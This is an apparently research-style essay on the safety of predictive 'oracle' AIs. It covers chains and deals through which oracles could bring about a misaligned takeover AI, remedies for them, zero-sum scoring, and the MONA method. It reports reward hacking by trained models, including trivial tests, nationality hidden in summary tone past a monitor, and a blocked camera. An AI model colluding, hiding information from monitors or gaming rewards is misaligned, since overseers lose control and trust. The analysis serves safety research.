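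- *Day 8.* This oracle gets its score on the morning of day 10, before the AI was due. But in its erasure world, people will probably still read the day-9 answer, so the AI is running by that evening and has all night to fix the market. The day-8 oracle therefore includes the design too.
- *Days 7 to 1.* The same reasoning applies to each earlier oracle. By the evening of day 1, the AI is running, about nine days early.

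Only the day-1 answer has to cause a takeover in the actual world. The later oracles matter because the day-1 oracle predicts what they will do. If the AI were due in ten years, daily oracles could bring it forward by ten years in the same way.

The chain needs several things to be true at once:

- A misaligned AI would eventually have appeared even if every oracle had been honest. The chain can speed up such an AI but can't create one. If several AIs are possible and only the misaligned ones would make this offer, the chain favours those.
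- The AI is the kind of agent that would pay in counterfactual mugging.
- Each oracle's horizon includes the next oracle's answer and leaves the resulting AI enough time to take control of the score. The horizons needn't be the same length.
- The answers have enough slack to carry the message, and readers act on it within the horizon. A message that leads to an AI next year is worth nothing to a two-day oracle.

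One dependable oracle would be enough to break the chain in the example. If all the others expected the day-5 oracle to answer honestly, the day-4 oracle would expect no AI to exist before its score was final. Neither it nor the oracles before it would have a reason to include the design.

### Deals between oracles

Armstrong also described a case that can arise even if nobody was otherwise going to build a misaligned AI. A bank's oracle forecasts share prices while a grain trader's oracle forecasts crop yields, and each has its own 1% chance of erasure. Each oracle can put in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. When the machine erases the bank's forecast, people still read the grain trader's 99% of the time. If they build the AI it describes, that AI can move share prices to match the bank's forecast. The AI doesn't need to care about other worlds to do this, because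 the grain trader's oracle designed it to reward the bank's oracle.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, an honest forecast averages 0.80, and making room for a design lowers the score by 0.01. If both oracles include a design, each can expect about 0.99. But each would do slightly better by leaving out its own design while the other included one. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Oracles that consider only the effects of their own answers defect by leaving the designs out, which is the safe outcome for people, and each averages 0.80.

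Some decision theorists think that sufficiently similar players should cooperate in such a game. Oesterheld, who applies the idea to civilisations in distant parts of the universe, explains that cooperating makes it more likely that a similar opponent also cooperates. This reasoning is usually called *superrationality*, Hofstadter's term. Two oracles running similar software would have good grounds for it, since whatever leads one to include a design probably leads the other to do the same.

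Building oracles that reason only about causes doesn't fully prevent the deal. In Armstrong's version, the AI rewards an oracle only if that oracle also included a design, which the AI can check after taking over. An oracle that expects its partner to include a design therefore does best by including one too, even on causal grounds. A superrational oracle can exploit this by committing itself to including the design, and a causal oracle that can read its code will then include one too. Armstrong says two causal oracles won't trade, which is true if each expects the other to answer honestly. But if each expects the other to include a design, neither has a reason to switch to an honest answer. An oracle that can't tell which of several copies it is may also choose as if it were choosing for all of them.

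An oracle may not even need to know that it has a partner. It could design an AI that looks for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. cousin_it thought this could happen early in oracles' development, because an oracle that knows less is less able to rule out partners. Armstrong considered the probability low at first, since the message has to produce an AI within the horizon. His reply is reasonable if the message is a number with a few significant figures, but less so if it is a forecast research paper.

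### Forecasts that make each other true

A commenter on Armstrong's work suggested a harder case, in which the oracles don't trade or even seek reward. Each oracle simulates what would happen if it were switched off and reports the result. The bank's oracle publishes share prices whose digits encode an AI, and the grain trader's publishes crop yields that encode the same one.

In the grain trader's simulation, there is no yield forecast, but people read the bank's share price forecast and the AI encoded in it somehow starts running. It takes control of world crop production and arranges the harvest so that the yields encode the AI itself, which makes a yield forecast containing that code accurate. In the bank's simulation, the AI encoded in the yield forecast arranges share prices in the same way.

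The commenter said that neither myopia nor causal reasoning would solve this. Each oracle already plans no further than its current answer and treats that answer as having no effect on what it forecasts. It only reports what happens in its simulation, so there is no motive for either fix to remove.

His claim holds up if it means that these precautions don't exclude the dangerous pair of forecasts. Let *F*(*c*) be the share prices that follow when people read only the yield forecast *c*, and *G*(*s*) the yields that follow when they read only the share forecast *s*. The two forecasts are consistent if

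s = F(c) and c = G(s)

An ordinary pair of forecasts can satisfy both equations, and so can the pair that encodes the AI. Accuracy alone doesn't favour either.

But this doesn't show that the oracles would ever produce the dangerous pair. Each has to simulate the other, which is simulating it, so the software needs a way to end the regress. If it starts from a world without forecasts and adds one forecast at a time, it should settle on the ordinary pair, unless an ordinary forecast contains an AI. If it starts from random digits and the AI takes 8,000 bits, the chance of producing its exact code is one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. The danger is more realistic if the software searches all consistent pairs for the one with the highest expected accuracy, because an AI that controls both markets makes them very easy to forecast.

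*Reflective oracles and superationality* discusses a mathematical device that can answer questions about programs, even programs that consult the device. Agents using it can reason about one another and consistently reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. So mutual simulation needn't end in contradiction. But a game can have several equilibria, just as the equations for *s* and *c* can have several solutions, and a consistent solution can still be harmful.

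### Keeping the oracles apart

Armstrong and the participants in these discussions proposed several remedies, mostly with the bucket chain in mind. Their effects on the other failures vary:

| Remedy | Split message | Bucket chain | Deal between oracles | Forecasts that make each other true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase every answer in the window together | No effect, since people read scored answers | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
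| Allow no overlapping horizons | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Pause for *N* days after an *N*-day oracle's erasure | No effect | Stops it | Stops it if oracles answer one at a time | Stops it if oracles answer one at a time |
| Discount later rewards heavily and threaten shutdown | Helps against a slow takeover | Helps against a slow takeover | Helps against a slow takeover | No effect on pure simulators |
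| Assume that similar systems output nothing | Helps if oracles answer simultaneously | Stops it if later oracles count as similar | Stops it unless a partner has committed | Stops it if the other oracle counts as similar |

*Erasing answers together* means that whenever the machine scores an oracle, it withholds every other oracle's answer until that score is final. The machine has to leave the withheld answers unscored, because scoring them would require further rounds of withholding, which could continue forever. As with a shared random draw, rival owners would have to agree to this, and they would have to define "every other oracle". An oracle that assigns some probability to the erasure missing another oracle may still choose an answer that relies on that oracle's cooperation.

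*Separate horizons* are simpler. The owners wait until one score is final before asking the next question, so oracles with a two-day horizon can answer every other day instead of daily. If everyone agrees on a single date that no horizon crosses, a chain can't pass that date, and all the oracles before it are safe from the chain, provided no misaligned AI appears before then by other means. Horizons of a few minutes would also help, and Armstrong saw this as a reason to let oracles with short horizons give longer answers.

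With the *pause*, the owners can use oracles as often as they like until an erasure occurs. Nobody can then question any oracle until the erased forecast is scored. At one question a day and a 1% erasure rate, oracles that forecast two days ahead would be unavailable about 2% of the time, and those that forecast 90 days ahead about 47% of the time. One participant suggested insurance to compensate owners for the gaps. The pause can't withdraw a forecast that another oracle has already published, so simultaneous oracles could still make a deal.

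Armstrong's *discounting* scheme has the oracle forecast a value continuously for a year. After an erasure, it collects reward throughout the year, mostly for the early forecasts, and loses everything if humans shut it down before the year ends. If the reward halves every week, an AI that takes over after ten weeks can offer only about a thousandth of the total, which wouldn't justify even a 1% risk of shutdown. But an AI that people build within a day of reading a message could still offer about 90% of the total. The discount must therefore shrink the reward faster than people can act on the message. The machine must also protect its record of earlier rewards, or an AI could rewrite the rewards for the whole year.

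The commenter's own remedy for his case was *assuming that similar systems are silent*. Each oracle would search its simulation for any process with the same logical structure as itself and delete that process's output. He compared this to a simulation in which the millionth digit of pi always comes out as 7, so that even the simulated maths books print a 7 there. The grain trader's simulation would then contain no share forecast, so no AI could come from it.

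Armstrong's related design for preventing deals has the oracle first assume that it and its copies give a fixed default answer. It works out how other oracles would respond, then picks its own best answer given those responses. A partner gains nothing by offering such an oracle a deal. But a partner that will include the oracle's design regardless can still get it to take part in a deal, so the oracle also has to recognise commitments made to get it to do so.

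It is hard to say which systems count as similar. If the bank and the grain trader bought their oracles from different companies, each oracle's search might miss the other oracle. Another commenter observed that people who get no answer from one oracle may build another that works. Like erasure, assuming silence produces forecasts of a world the readers aren't in.

### Making predictors compete

All these remedies limit what one oracle can gain from another. Economists and computer scientists have studied a different arrangement, in which two predictors answer the same question and each predictor's gain is the other's loss. It is mainly meant to stop predictors from steering their readers.

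Better scoring of a single predictor solves only part of the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast a *fixed point* if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after people have heard it. The paper shows that a suitable score can bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the owners like for yes-or-no questions on which the forecast has limited influence. No score can do this for questions with more than two outcomes. In the paper's simulations, prediction errors were often larger than 5 to 10%.

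The owners can instead ask what would happen under each action they might take, then choose an action. This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome of any fully specified action, but the predictor can now influence which action they choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm. Action A has a 50% chance of a good outcome and action B has a 25% chance. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurs.

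If the predictor is honest, the owners choose A and its expected score is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If it says that A has only a 20% chance, the owners choose B, and its honest forecast for B has an expected score of about −0.56. Lying gives the higher expected score because B's outcome is easier to predict, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody tries A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the owners always choose the action that looks best.

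Hudson adds another predictor and gives each one its own score minus its rival's:

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

Here *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two forecasts for the chosen action, and *q* is the true distribution of outcomes. If the predictors disagree about an action, the owners believe the more favourable forecast. Suppose one predictor now gives A a 20% chance while its rival honestly gives it 50%. The owners still choose A. The false forecast scores about −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so lying lowers the first predictor's score by about 0.22. Steering the owners to B wouldn't help either, because an easier question raises both scores equally.

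Hudson proves that if the predictors have the same true beliefs, in every equilibrium the owners choose the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and both forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for rejected actions may still be wrong, though a predictor gains nothing by misreporting them, and its rival can exploit a large enough error. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum ones give this guarantee. This suggests that such honesty won't arise by accident from ordinary training.

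The actions also have to be specific. If a professor asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor can still influence what she orders there. Describing the actions in more detail leaves less for the predictor to influence but creates more options. Hudson shows that the owners can search them by repeatedly comparing halves of the list, so 1,024 options take ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded steering. Models trained without a competing model became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the simulated decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions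 of one model also removed steering that the model had already learned, faster than training that simply stopped rewarding it. These results show that the incentive works in a setting built to match the theory, but they are much weaker evidence about a predictor that models its readers in detail.

The assumption of shared beliefs is the main weakness. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a companion post on the same project, considers an uninformed rival that assigns every outcome the same probability. In the example, that rival scores −0.69 whichever action the owners choose. The informed predictor would earn 0 if they chose A and about 0.13 if they chose B, so it again has a reason to steer them towards B. The post expresses doubt that any score can ensure honesty when the predictors have private information. It conjectures that they might converge on the same beliefs if they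 repeatedly announced forecasts, but this is hard to prove because they could lie strategically in the early rounds.

Two copies of one model would share the same beliefs, but each copy has to treat the other's answer as fixed. A superrational copy would expect its rival to give the same answer, so it would score zero whatever it said and have no reason to be accurate. The method therefore relies on the same causal reasoning that partly protected against deals. A deal between the two rivals would be pointless as long as the formula determines their rewards, because no AI could raise both scores at once. A deal with an oracle outside the pair would still be possible.

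A reader of an early version of the proposal asked whether two predictors needed to compete. One could recommend an action and be rewarded for how much the owners liked the outcome, while the other could forecast what would follow. This works even if the predictors' beliefs differ. Hudson's side replied that people would be safer choosing for themselves after seeing the forecasts than leaving the choice to a predictor trained to please them. The reader answered that a forecast covering many possible outcomes is much harder to judge than a single result, so competing predictors might gain by finding actions whose forecasts merely look good. This seems a serious objection for complicated decisions.

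Zero-sum scoring helps less if the owners ask for an ordinary forecast instead of one for each action. In an arrangement described in the companion post, one predictor announces a forecast, and its rivals see it before making their own, which stay hidden until the outcome is known. If a fixed point exists, they all forecast the same one, and none of them gains by favoring a particular one. The post calls this a second-best solution and warns that the chosen fixed point could still be disastrous. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the only fixed point is 10.5, so the competing predictors would make the same self-fulfilling forecast as a lone oracle scored on the published result.

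## Asking for code or plans that will be carried out

Competing predictors can forecast the results of each trade an investment fund might make, but the fund may prefer a program that trades for it. The fund wants to run this program, so it can't make the answer safe by limiting it to a number or by never running it. The fund can still choose how to score the program, how much to ask for at once, and what to check before running it.

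### What one week's profit selects

Suppose the fund asks an oracle for a trading program. A machine gives the program a small sum of money, runs it in the market for a week and scores the oracle on the profit. A fixed rule that buys shares when they fall 2% below their monthly average and sells them when they recover would earn 100. A learning agent that tries many strategies and moves money into the ones that work would earn 130. An oracle with answer-level myopia would submit the learning agent because it earns the higher score.

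The fund then keeps the program running. The fixed rule may lose money in its second week, but anyone who has read it can work out what it will do at any given price. The learning agent's behaviour depends on what it learned in the first week. It might learn that its own large orders move prices, and start placing orders to mislead other traders. A different learning agent that never learns to do this might also earn 130 in the first week, but the oracle's objective would not favour it over the first.

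Some programs do well in a short test because their losses come later. For example, a program could sell three-month insurance against a market crash, collect 150 in premiums during the test, and then ruin the fund if the market crashes in the second month. The fund could deduct the value of outstanding contracts from the program's score, but someone has to think of that in advance. A longer test would catch more of these losses but also give the program more time to do damage.

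### Asking a reviewer instead

The fund could instead have a reviewer read the program before it runs and score how useful it is likely to be over several years. A reviewer who understands the fixed rule might give it 8 out of 10. She can't tell what the learning agent will do in its second week, so she gives the agent 4. The oracle now does best by submitting the fixed rule, and the fund gives up about 30 a week to avoid a risk it can't measure.

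Scoring by approval has a weakness, since reassuring comments in the code may raise a reviewer's mark but can't raise a week's profit. But scoring by profit rewards a harmful method that nobody understands, as long as it works during the test, while a reviewer will reward that method only if it looks good to her. The fund loses this protection if she sees the profit before she gives her mark, because a profit of 130 would probably make her think better of the learning agent.

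### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned scoring by approval into a training method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") and tested it on tasks with several steps. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps and that no human notices.

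In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each action with the rewards that come after it. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the system learns to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where *T* is the last step. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

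where rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

For example, suppose a system writes ten tests and then a program to pass them. If it writes ten varied tests, they score 1.0 for quality, but the program passes only seven and scores 0.7. If it writes ten copies of one trivial test, they score 0.8, and the program passes them all and scores 1.0. Ordinary training uses the total score, so it favours the trivial tests, which total 1.8, over the varied ones, which total 1.7. MONA uses only the quality score when it trains the first step, so it favours the varied tests.

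Farquhar and colleagues ran almost this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. A second copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the system trained in the ordinary way was hacking its reward heavily. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA system wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the other system but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

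In their second task, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The rewarded decision earned +1 and the other earned −1, so a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

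The system trained in the ordinary way scored above that ceiling, although the monitor hardly ever penalised it. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was favourable. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little money the applicant had left. The MONA system scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

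In the third task, Camera Dropbox, the system should push one box into a hole on a four-by-four grid, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. But the system can also push a box in front of the camera to block its view, then push both boxes into the hole and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original experiment's published data, that ordinary training ended with this hack in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never did and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. MONA could also remove the hack from a system that already used it every time, so it does more than keep a system from discovering the hack.

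These results show that MONA removes a known incentive in small tasks that the researchers designed to include it. The two language tasks have only two steps each. The team also built an auction task, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude, but the bidders never colluded consistently, so the task couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### What MONA costs and leaves open

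A MONA system can do better than the expert who oversees it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly optimised MONA system earns at least as much reward as the expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. This is because the system always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over next, and the expert's own choice is always one of the options.

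But the system won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. The paper's example is move 37 of a 2016 game of Go, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that surprised experts but turned out to be excellent. Ordinary training could find such a move because winning at Go has an exact definition. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because those systems can do only limited harm. They developed it for systems far more capable than their overseers.

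MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a system could write good tests and then a program that recognises each test and prints the expected output. The experiment included a small penalty for long programs to discourage this. The system still gains by misleading the overseer about its current action, because the overseer is part of the current step.

The method also doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid hacks with several steps. The system may carry out the first half of one because that half happens to earn approval, and then have just as much incentive to carry out the second. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. That seems right, but it depends on how often steps that set up a hack look good for other reasons.

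The most important limit for someone who wants a trading program is the size of each step. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A complete program that will run for years is a single step for the oracle that writes it. The oracle in the example was already myopic when it submitted the learning agent, so shortening its horizon wouldn't have helped. The fund would have to ask for smaller pieces, perhaps first a list of the data the program may use, then the rule for buying, then the rule for selling. The reviewer would approve each piece on its merits, and later profits wouldn't affect the scores of earlier pieces.

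### Where the foresight comes from

A system trained with MONA may still carry out long plans, but training doesn't teach it to value their distant results. The overseer has to supply that foresight, so the method's safety depends on how the overseer forms an opinion.

In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task personally. This excludes many good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action would be if the system continued the task, without watching what the system actually does. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole plan being carried out and rewards the first action for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

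A version between these extremes failed in the loan task. The researchers gave each summary to a separate, frozen copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The system quickly learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the outcome. No human had approved of this trick, but it was rewarded because the approval depended on the copy's decision.

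On his podcast AXRP, Filan discussed a harder case with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, in which the overseer can tell that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. An overseer who doesn't foresee that a hack will earn a high reward won't give its first step special approval, and one who sees exactly how the hack works will reject it.

Filan's example was a system that creates an opaque optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer knows that the optimiser will pursue its stated goal but can't foresee how. The learning agent in the trading example is one such optimiser. A reviewer may correctly predict that it will earn 130 a week, give it a high mark for that reason, and never consider that it might mislead other traders. Lindner replied that the reviewer would then be basing approval on the predicted outcome, which the method is supposed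 to avoid. He had no general solution. Filan doubted that a ban on approving optimisers would work, because so many things count as optimisers.

A reviewer could still use a narrower rule for trading programs and refuse any that change their own strategy while running. That would exclude the learning agent, however much profit the reviewer expected from it. A clever author might disguise learning as ordinary record-keeping, so the reviewer would also have to check what data the program stores and how it uses that data.

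Human approval is expensive, so developers would probably train a model to imitate it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to estimate the probability of the intended behaviour and another to estimate the probability of the hack, then used the difference as the approval. His best run produced no hacks, but the system did what he intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his settings had only one run. Heath notes that a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe once the system became competent.

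### Can people check a powerful answer?

Scoring by approval assumes that people can recognise a good program or plan when they see one. Yudkowsky disputes this for the answers that would matter most. His argument appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He has in mind an answer powerful enough to save the world, for example by preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

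1. People can't already do what the answer would achieve, or they wouldn't need the AI.
2. The answer therefore relies on something that the AI knows and people don't, if only that this series of actions leads to the desired result.
3. People who lack that knowledge can't work out everything the actions will cause.
4. If they could foresee every effect, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field.

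He concludes that no answer is both powerful enough to save the world and possible for humans to check before they use it.

The usual reply is that checking work is easier than producing it. MONA relies on this, since its overseer may approve plans that the overseer couldn't have made. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea that he wouldn't have had himself. He thought a system trained on such judgments could become much better at research than he is, especially if stronger researchers did the judging.

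Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought move 37 was a poor example of an idea that humans can't evaluate. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, took the move seriously when he returned to the board, and the commentators found it unusual but didn't dismiss it. Some of the opening moves that Go programs discovered are harder to judge at first, but players may understand them after looking ten moves ahead in a game of about 200. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a model of a strong amateur, to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. This would be a useful experiment, though in Go all the information is visible and no move can have effects outside the game.

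Yudkowsky's third step seems correct, but people don't usually need to foresee everything an answer will cause. Doctors can test a new drug on a few hundred patients without understanding all its effects, and stop if it harms them. This works when people can try the answer on a small scale and its faults show up early. It doesn't work for a plan that can only be carried out once, or for a program that behaves differently when it controls more money, and the answers Yudkowsky has in mind are more likely to be like these.

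The author's motives also matter. Lindner's students aren't trying to slip a flaw past him, whereas Yudkowsky compares the AI to an unaligned human who is as clever as the reader and is trying to fool them. A truly myopic oracle has no plan to fool the reader, but scoring it by approval still selects for answers that look good, as in BoMAI's sealed room. Checking has to be reliable even for answers selected this way, which is a higher standard than most student proposals require.

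Two entries in *Contest* would use low-bandwidth oracles to help with the checking. In "Bug Finder", the oracle names a place in a program and a type of fault from a fixed list. Experts inspect that place, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a fault they find. For a program of 10,000 lines and a list of 20 types of fault, there are 200,000 possible answers, or about 18 bits. In "Plan Criticism", people list possible lines of criticism of a plan to build a safe AI, and the oracle picks the one it predicts will be most useful. As with the research projects, they score its choice against a random one.

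Both ideas save reviewers a lot of searching, and they work best on faults that are hard to find but easy to understand. The oracle in "Bug Finder" gets no reward for a fault that the experts wouldn't recognise even after being told where to look, and the critics of a plan can only choose from objections that somebody thought to list.

Checking takes time even when it is easy. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At that share, reviewers have more than four lines from Claude to check for every line a person wrote. Other AI systems can do some of the reviewing, but then the fund in the example would need to know how anyone had checked those systems.

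Training a system against automatic checks can also make hidden faults more likely. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system that learns to make money by sending ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the code, so ordinary training teaches the system to compress the code until the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, the system would gain nothing by compressing the code unless the overseer thought compression helped. A fund could take a similar precaution by using its scanner to reject programs without feeding the scanner's results back into training.

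### Programs that come with a proof

A requested program can come with a machine-checked proof that it meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what it must and mustn't do. As with a mathematical theorem, the proof can be checked without trusting its author. The user can read only the specification, which may be one page long for a program of thousands of lines.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea from programs to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

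The trading program shows why the world model is necessary. The rule "Never send an order for more than 1,000 shares" concerns only the program, so a proof can settle it, but "Never lose more than 5% of the fund's money overnight" also depends on the market. In a world model where no share ever falls by more than 20% overnight, a program that never keeps more than a quarter of the fund in shares can lose at most 0.25 × 20% = 5%. The proof is correct, but if shares fall by 40% one night, the fund can lose 10%.

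A specification also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of or couldn't express. A program could obey both rules while sending and cancelling thousands of small orders to mislead other traders. Nobody has a complete formal definition of misleading a trader, so the buyer would have to ban particular patterns of orders and hope the list was long enough. Even a simple specification can have gaps. If a sorting program only has to produce a list in ascending order, it can always return an empty list, so the specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

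A person should write the specification, or at least approve it before anyone asks for the program. If the oracle writes both and a single score covers them, a weak specification makes the rest of the work easier. The same problem arose in MONA's programming task, where the system trained in the ordinary way wrote trivial tests and then passed them.

AI systems can already do some of this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, but on only 27% of those in Lean. Newer models probably do better. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk will come from errors in the specification and the world model.

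A proof can be useful even for a learning agent that nobody understands. The fund can put a small, fixed program between the agent and the stock exchange to block any order above 1,000 shares. If the fund proves that this program works, it knows that no larger order will get through, whatever the agent learns, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the exchange. The agent can still mislead other traders with orders within the limit.

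### When a machine carries out every answer

So far, a person has decided whether to run each program, but owners can remove that step to save time. In the *Contest* entry "Superintelligent Agents", Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle what a committee of humans would recommend doing next. A machine carries out the predicted recommendation, which can include asking the oracle another question. If an erasure occurs, the real committee meets and makes a recommendation, and the machine scores the oracle's prediction against it.

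The committee can use this loop to plan. For each of several possible actions, it recommends asking what would happen if the machine took that action. It then recommends asking what the committee would choose if it knew those predictions. The machine asks all these questions and carries out the final choice. A committee actually meets only if an erasure occurs. Dai noted that a committee could implement various kinds of superintelligent agent this way, depending on what it recommended.

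The loop can pursue a goal for years even if each answer comes from a perfectly myopic oracle. The oracle doesn't choose Monday's answer for its effects on Tuesday, but the predicted committee plans ahead and can recommend buying a computer on Monday because it will be useful on Tuesday. The purchases, files and money remain after the oracle's score is final, so the next answer can build on them. The committee supplies the foresight, much as an overseer does in a MONA system.

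If the predictions are good and the committee is sensible, this could be a useful and fairly safe agent. But if the oracle predicts that a misaligned AI will control the committee's recommendations by the time the machine scores the answer, the machine will carry out that AI's choice. In the discussion of the contest, Dai compared his entry with cousin_it's proposal to forecast a message from the future. That message could also recommend an action, but Dai's machine would act faster because it wouldn't wait for a human to read the answer.

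That speed also makes rare errors happen sooner. Suppose one answer in 100,000 would start a disaster. A person who spends ten minutes on each answer can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so a disastrous one would come up about once every six years, and the person might notice it. A machine that carries out one answer every second would reach a disastrous one about every 28 hours.

Evan Hubinger entered a related scheme in which the oracle predicts how a human would answer a question if the human could consult the oracle about smaller questions. Another participant worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in ways that made the human's final answer easier to predict. An oracle that optimizes only its present answer has no incentive to do this. To rule it out for an oracle that optimizes more than that, the owners would have to score an answer only when the machine had also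 erased all the answers below it. Humans would then have to do all the work themselves. If each question led to ten smaller ones, there would be 100,000 questions five levels down.

A commenter pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with an argument that persuades the reader to return the same argument as their own answer. Because the oracle is scored on how closely it predicts the human's answer, it would get a perfect score at every level where a human consulted it. The argument would be an active answer whose only effect is to get people to repeat it. The example assumes that such an argument exists, which seems doubtful for a careful reader with a narrow question, but the owners can't rule it out from the scores.

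*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful AI that isn't an agent. This "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain it is. It wouldn't have goals of its own in the world. But its owners could make it part of an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most increase their wealth and having a machine carry out each answer. Together, the AI and the machine would pursue the goal set by the question, even if the AI itself remained as disinterested as its designers intended.

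The paper also suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a machine would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. This restores a check on the agent without slowing it to human speed. The limit has to reflect how often the agent acts. If the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, an agent that acts every second and stays just below it would cause a disaster about every twelve days on average.

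If an agent asks to start a trading program, the guardrail's estimate must also cover everything the program will do while it runs. That forecast may be manageable for the fixed rule, but for the learning agent, the guardrail would have to predict what the agent will learn. The owners could instead have the guardrail check each order separately, but a small order may look harmless even when it belongs to a series that misleads other traders.

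## Checking that training produced a short-sighted system

A guardrail is useful only if its estimates of harm aren't skewed by other goals. If it also had the goal of staying in use, it might approve risky trades to avoid being replaced for blocking too many. Most of the designs so far assume a system whose only goal is its present score, but developers can't write that goal into a neural network. They train the network by rewarding one answer at a time, and the result may have a different goal.

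Suppose developers train an oracle on ten years of old share prices. One possible network optimises the accuracy of each forecast separately. Another optimises the total accuracy of all the forecasts it will ever make. Forecasts can't change old prices, and no answer changes which question comes next, so both networks do best by giving their most accurate forecast every time, and they get identical scores. Their answers differ only in use, when a forecast can affect what people ask next year.

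Even then, the difference may not show up in the scores. A network with longer-term aims can pursue them through details of its answers that barely affect its score, such as the last digits of a long decimal. If the fund asks for a trading program and two programs would earn the same profit in the test week, the network can, without lowering its score, pick the one that will make the fund more dependent on it.

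### Aims that fit the same training data

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* classifies the predictors that training on historical data could produce. It mainly distinguishes *consequence-blind* oracles, which ignore every effect of their answers when choosing them, from *consequence-aware* oracles, which take those effects into account. For example, if predicting a price rise would cause one, a consequence-aware oracle can find several forecasts that would come true, while a consequence-blind oracle treats the world as fixed and looks for the one forecast that fits it.

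Erasing a counterfactual oracle's answers doesn't guarantee that it will ignore their effects on readers, because it may still know that people usually read its answers. The post compares the oracle to someone asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress their friends in the real one.

A myopic oracle may still take account of how its answer affects readers, and sway them to make its present forecast come true. Among oracles with longer-term aims, one that maximises total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error would do best if nobody asked it anything again. An oracle might also aim to have its past forecasts proved right, in which case it would make an old forecast come true if it later got the chance.

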